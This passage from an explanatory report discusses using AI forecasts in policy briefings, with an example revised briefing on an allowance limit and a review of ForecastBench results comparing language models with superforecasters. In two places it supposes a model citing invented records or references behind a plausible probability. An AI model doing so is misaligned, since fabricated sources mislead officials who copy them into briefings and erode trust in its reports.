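> If the limit rises to 42 days, it is very likely (80–95%) that fewer than 500 residents will lose the allowance because of absence next winter, compared with 1,000 last winter. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because the office's records are complete but cover only one winter. According to those records, 620 of the 1,000 residents were away for 29 to 42 days and 380 were away for longer. If residents travel as they did last winter, as we assume, about 380 would lose the allowance. But a longer limit might encourage longer trips, and the total would reach 500 if absences of more than 42 days rose by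 about a third. We would raise our estimate if reports of such absences were well above last winter's by the end of December. We removed the earlier claim about a neighbouring region because we found no source for it.

The new version also drops the recommendation, which depends on what the ministry values as well as on the forecast. A manager who shortens the briefing can still delete the second paragraph. The office should therefore require every later version to keep the likelihood, confidence level and sources with each main judgement.

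Following the directive does not make a forecast accurate. A model could use the same structure but cite invented records, so staff must check them. Staff also need the model's track record to judge the probability it gives. If only half of its "very likely" forecasts come true, the careful wording makes the error easier to measure but does not correct it.

### How well models forecast events

ForecastBench measures such a record by asking about future events, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. Epoch AI explains that some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and that software generates the rest from databases of prices, economic figures and armed conflicts. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts.

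The gap between language models and superforecasters has narrowed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.10 by always giving the favoured outcome an 89% chance, and about 0.08 by always giving it 91%. The gap to the best model later fell to 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity for November 2026.

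Parity seems to have come earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. This result is compatible with parity but does not prove it.

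The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **Old human forecasts.** The superforecasters made theirs in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.
- **Many entries.** Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* object that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. They also say that many questions favour access to data over judgement. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.
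- **Help from the market.** Systems receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench reliably beat that price, including the superforecasters' median forecast. An official's question often has no market price to start from.

Professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons on Metaculus, a forecasting website, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the gap was widest in the last one, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. One of the four results could have been due to chance (p = 0.079). All four predate the systems that reached parity on ForecastBench, so they are weak evidence about those systems.

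The July results include no separate calibration error for the systems or the superforecasters, so a system could match the superforecasters' Brier score and still be more overconfident.

### What forecasting scores mean for policy advice

The results support using the best systems for precise questions with a clear deadline, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% in June. They are weaker evidence of how well an ordinary chatbot would answer such questions, because Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. An official who types one question into Copilot is unlikely to get the same process.

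Policy advice also requires forecasts of what would happen under each option, but officials can observe the outcome of only the option they choose. If the ministry keeps the 28-day limit, nobody will learn whether the forecast for 42 days was right. If it raises the limit and fewer than 500 residents lose the allowance, something else may have caused part of the fall. Similarly, once the group had excluded the away fans from the Birmingham match, nobody could find out how much disorder their presence would have caused.

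Forecasting tests also score only the probability, not the explanation. A system could give a good probability but support it with an invented match or reference, which an official might copy into a briefing. Even with an accurate forecast, officials would still have to make a value judgment about how much risk of disorder justifies excluding a group of fans.

An office can still measure part of a model's reliability by recording its forecasts of routine events, such as the number of claims by the end of January, and scoring them later. The office needs many forecasts because luck can affect the scores. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with noticeable random errors beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question contests.
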